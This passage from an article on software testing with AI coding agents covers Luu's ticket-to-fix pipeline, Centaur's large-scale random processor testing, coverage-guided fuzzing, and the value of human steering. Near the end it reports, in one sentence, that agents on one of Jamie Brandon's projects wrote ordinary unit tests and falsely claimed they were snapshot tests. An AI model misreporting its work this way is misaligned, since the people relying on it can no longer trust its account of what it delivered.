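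Luu has not managed to build a loop that keeps improving software without outside feedback. That feedback can come from a person who checks in occasionally, or from releasing a change to a small share of users and monitoring logs, error rates and support tickets. It becomes more important as agents make more changes, because when they ship hundreds or thousands a day, anything the tests don't protect soon gets worse.

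At work, Luu built a pipeline that turns support tickets into proposed fixes, which a person reviews. For each bug, it also tries to extend the tests so they would catch the bug if it returned, and perhaps expose related bugs. Luu knows of no false alarms among the fixes so far, but says the pipeline works only "ok-ish".

Support tickets reveal only some problems. Luu found that major incidents typically affected about 200 users for every ticket, and guesses that the ratio is well above 1,000 for many less serious bugs. Tickets also arrive only after a bug has reached users. Still, a ticket can reveal a missing feature or a wrong expected value, which a coverage report can't.

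### Random testing at Centaur

Luu is nevertheless optimistic about testing with agents, largely because of experience at Centaur, a small company in Texas that designed processors compatible with Intel's. When Luu left in 2013, it had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers, for whom testing was a full career rather than a side task. They wrote almost no tests by hand and no unit tests. Instead, about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock:

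1. About 80% of the machines ran newly generated random tests.
2. One or two engineers examined the failures, rejected false alarms and corrected the test generator when it had caused them.
3. When a test exposed a real bug, the company kept that test permanently.
4. The other 20% of the machines reran these old tests. The full set took three months.
5. Before submitting a change, engineers ran a much smaller selection that took about ten minutes.

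Engineers at Centaur asked for a code review only when they thought something was especially tricky. The company once had a group read all the code as an experiment, and as Luu remembers it, the group found only a handful of bugs. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu recalls only two bugs that customers found in seven and a half years of processor work, one of them a manufacturing defect.

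Luu's main argument is that running a thousand different tests a day is more efficient than running the same test a thousand times, because different tests are more likely to find something new. Centaur spent an estimated 55% of its effort on testing, but Luu thinks this explains only part of its advantage over ordinary software companies.

These figures are one former employee's recollections, and random testing wasn't Centaur's only safeguard. The HCSS conference abstract *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors* (2021) dates the company's use of formal verification to 2007. That work began with an analysis of Centaur's arithmetic design in ACL2, one of the tools that Luu's agents used to little effect. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) describes Centaur's methods at the time Luu worked there.

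Processors are also easier to test randomly because the instruction set defines what each instruction should do, whereas ordinary business software often lacks a complete definition of correct behavior. Luu rejects the general objection that hardware testing methods don't suit software, and reports using them successfully on every kind of software that skeptics suggested. Others who tried this approach also found bugs, including the developers Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, who found some in their own code, the HTML specification and the three main browsers.

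Coverage can still help guide input generation in this approach. Luu once wrote a function that fails only when 64 particular bits are all 1, so a purely random input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of exposing the bug. A generator that works like AFL found it almost immediately. Luu designed the function so that each additional correct bit changed the coverage, which the generator would be able to use as a sign of progress. With good starting inputs, though, trying special values, as AFL does, was enough to find the bug without that feedback.

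### Giving agents a structure to extend

Luu usually steers agents, which explains why Luu succeeds with them even though they did poorly in the experiment. An agent asked to write a fuzzer often finds real bugs within minutes, but its choice of inputs leaves obvious gaps. Luu reviews its work and adds a few sentences of direction. Once a person has set up a sensible way to generate tests and sort the failures, agents can extend that setup with little supervision.

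The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu about a similar experience with snapshot tests. On one project, agents wrote ordinary unit tests and claimed they were snapshot tests. On another, they wrote reasonable tests after Brandon moved the tests into a separate package and told the agents to keep them there. Willison finds that agents write better tests in projects that already have good ones to imitate. Aftandilian, who used agents to write a text-searching library called SafeRE, divided up the tasks, reviewed the code and redirected the agents when necessary.

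These are reports from experienced programmers about their own projects. Luu's experiment measured what agents do after a brief instruction, but no group had a person checking the tests and correcting the agent along the way.
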